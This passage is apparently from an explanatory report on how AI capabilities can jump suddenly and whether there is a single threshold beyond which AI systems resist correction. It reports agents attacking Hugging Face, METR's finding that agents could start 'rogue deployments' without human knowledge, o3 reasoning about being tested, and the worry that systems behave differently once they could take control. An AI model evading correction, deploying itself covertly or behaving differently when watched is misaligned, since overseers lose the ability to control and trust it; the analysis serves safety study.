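OpenAI's two settings for Sol show how a developer can bring out abilities that a model already has. Customers could use the settings as soon as they knew about them. If a similar update made an agent dangerous, the company could reverse the update on its own servers, but users who had learned how it worked might rebuild it in their own scaffolds.

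Outsiders can cause the most sudden change because they may not need a training run or the developer's help. For instance, the searchable log that Fox and colleagues added to their scaffold helped models from two companies. A dangerous scaffold could also be reused across models, and no single company could withdraw it. A company that hosts its model can still look for misuse and block accounts, but nobody can do this when people run published weights on their own computers.

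A new ability can develop gradually during training yet seem sudden to people outside the company. Staff can test versions saved during training, as OpenAI did when it measured o3's growing tendency to reason about being tested, but the public sees only the released model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies.

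Even outside reviewers with unusual access can report their findings late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, almost four months later. At recent rates, the time horizon doubles in about that time. Unreleased models can also do harm, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model.

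Outsiders who want to train a new ability need suitable tasks, computing power and a model that already succeeds at least occasionally. Training usually takes longer than changing a scaffold, but it can be affordable, as R1's post-training was. If outsiders train a model from published weights, nobody else may know about the new ability until the outsiders use it. If they train through the developer's own service, the developer can monitor the training and delete the resulting model.

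### One threshold or many partial failures

Some researchers, including many at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect one critical threshold, above which an AI system can prevent people from correcting it. People can shut down a less capable system that misbehaves and learn from the mistake, but they may not get another chance after the first serious failure above the threshold. If they are right, safety methods would have to work on the first system that crosses it, even though researchers could test them only on weaker ones.

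Others expect a long period in which AI systems are capable enough to cause serious harm but not to escape human control permanently. During this period, researchers could study real misbehaviour, improve their methods by trial and error, and use the systems to help make later ones safe.

Smooth progress is consistent with both views, because a smoothly rising ability can still cross a critical threshold. The speed of progress determines how long the period of partial failures lasts. To use invented numbers, suppose serious but correctable failures begin at a time horizon of 40 hours and correction becomes impossible at 640 hours. The time horizon would have to double four times between those points, though it is only a crude measure of danger.

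| What happens to the horizon | Time between the two levels |
|---|---|
| Doubles every seven months | 28 months |
| Doubles every four months | 16 months |
| Doubles every two months | 8 months |
| Doubles every four months, with one sudden 6.5-fold gain | 5 months |

A jump as large as the one AISI got from larger token budgets would therefore remove about two-thirds of the 16 months, and a 16-fold jump would remove all of them. This is the main way that jumps support the view that there is one threshold. Latent abilities strengthen the case, because a model could pass its tests, enter wide use and then become much more capable when someone changes its scaffold. AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the period by making abilities grow faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had no confidence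 in this conclusion.

The record so far gives some support to the view that dangerous agency will arrive gradually. Broad measures have sped up but haven't jumped nearly as much as single benchmarks, and partial failures have already happened. METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, outside researchers were able to study the agents' records. Agents therefore became capable of serious misconduct before they could reliably resist correction.

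People who expect a single threshold can accept this evidence, because every failure researchers have studied came from a system they could still stop. Their deeper worry is that a system might behave differently once it could succeed in taking control, so lessons from weaker systems would no longer apply. Neither a jump in benchmark scores nor a smooth trend shows whether this would happen. Jumps in ability also don't show what an agent will try to do, or whether its developer will notice early signs of misconduct and act on them. A long period of partial failures helps only if people fix what went wrong.
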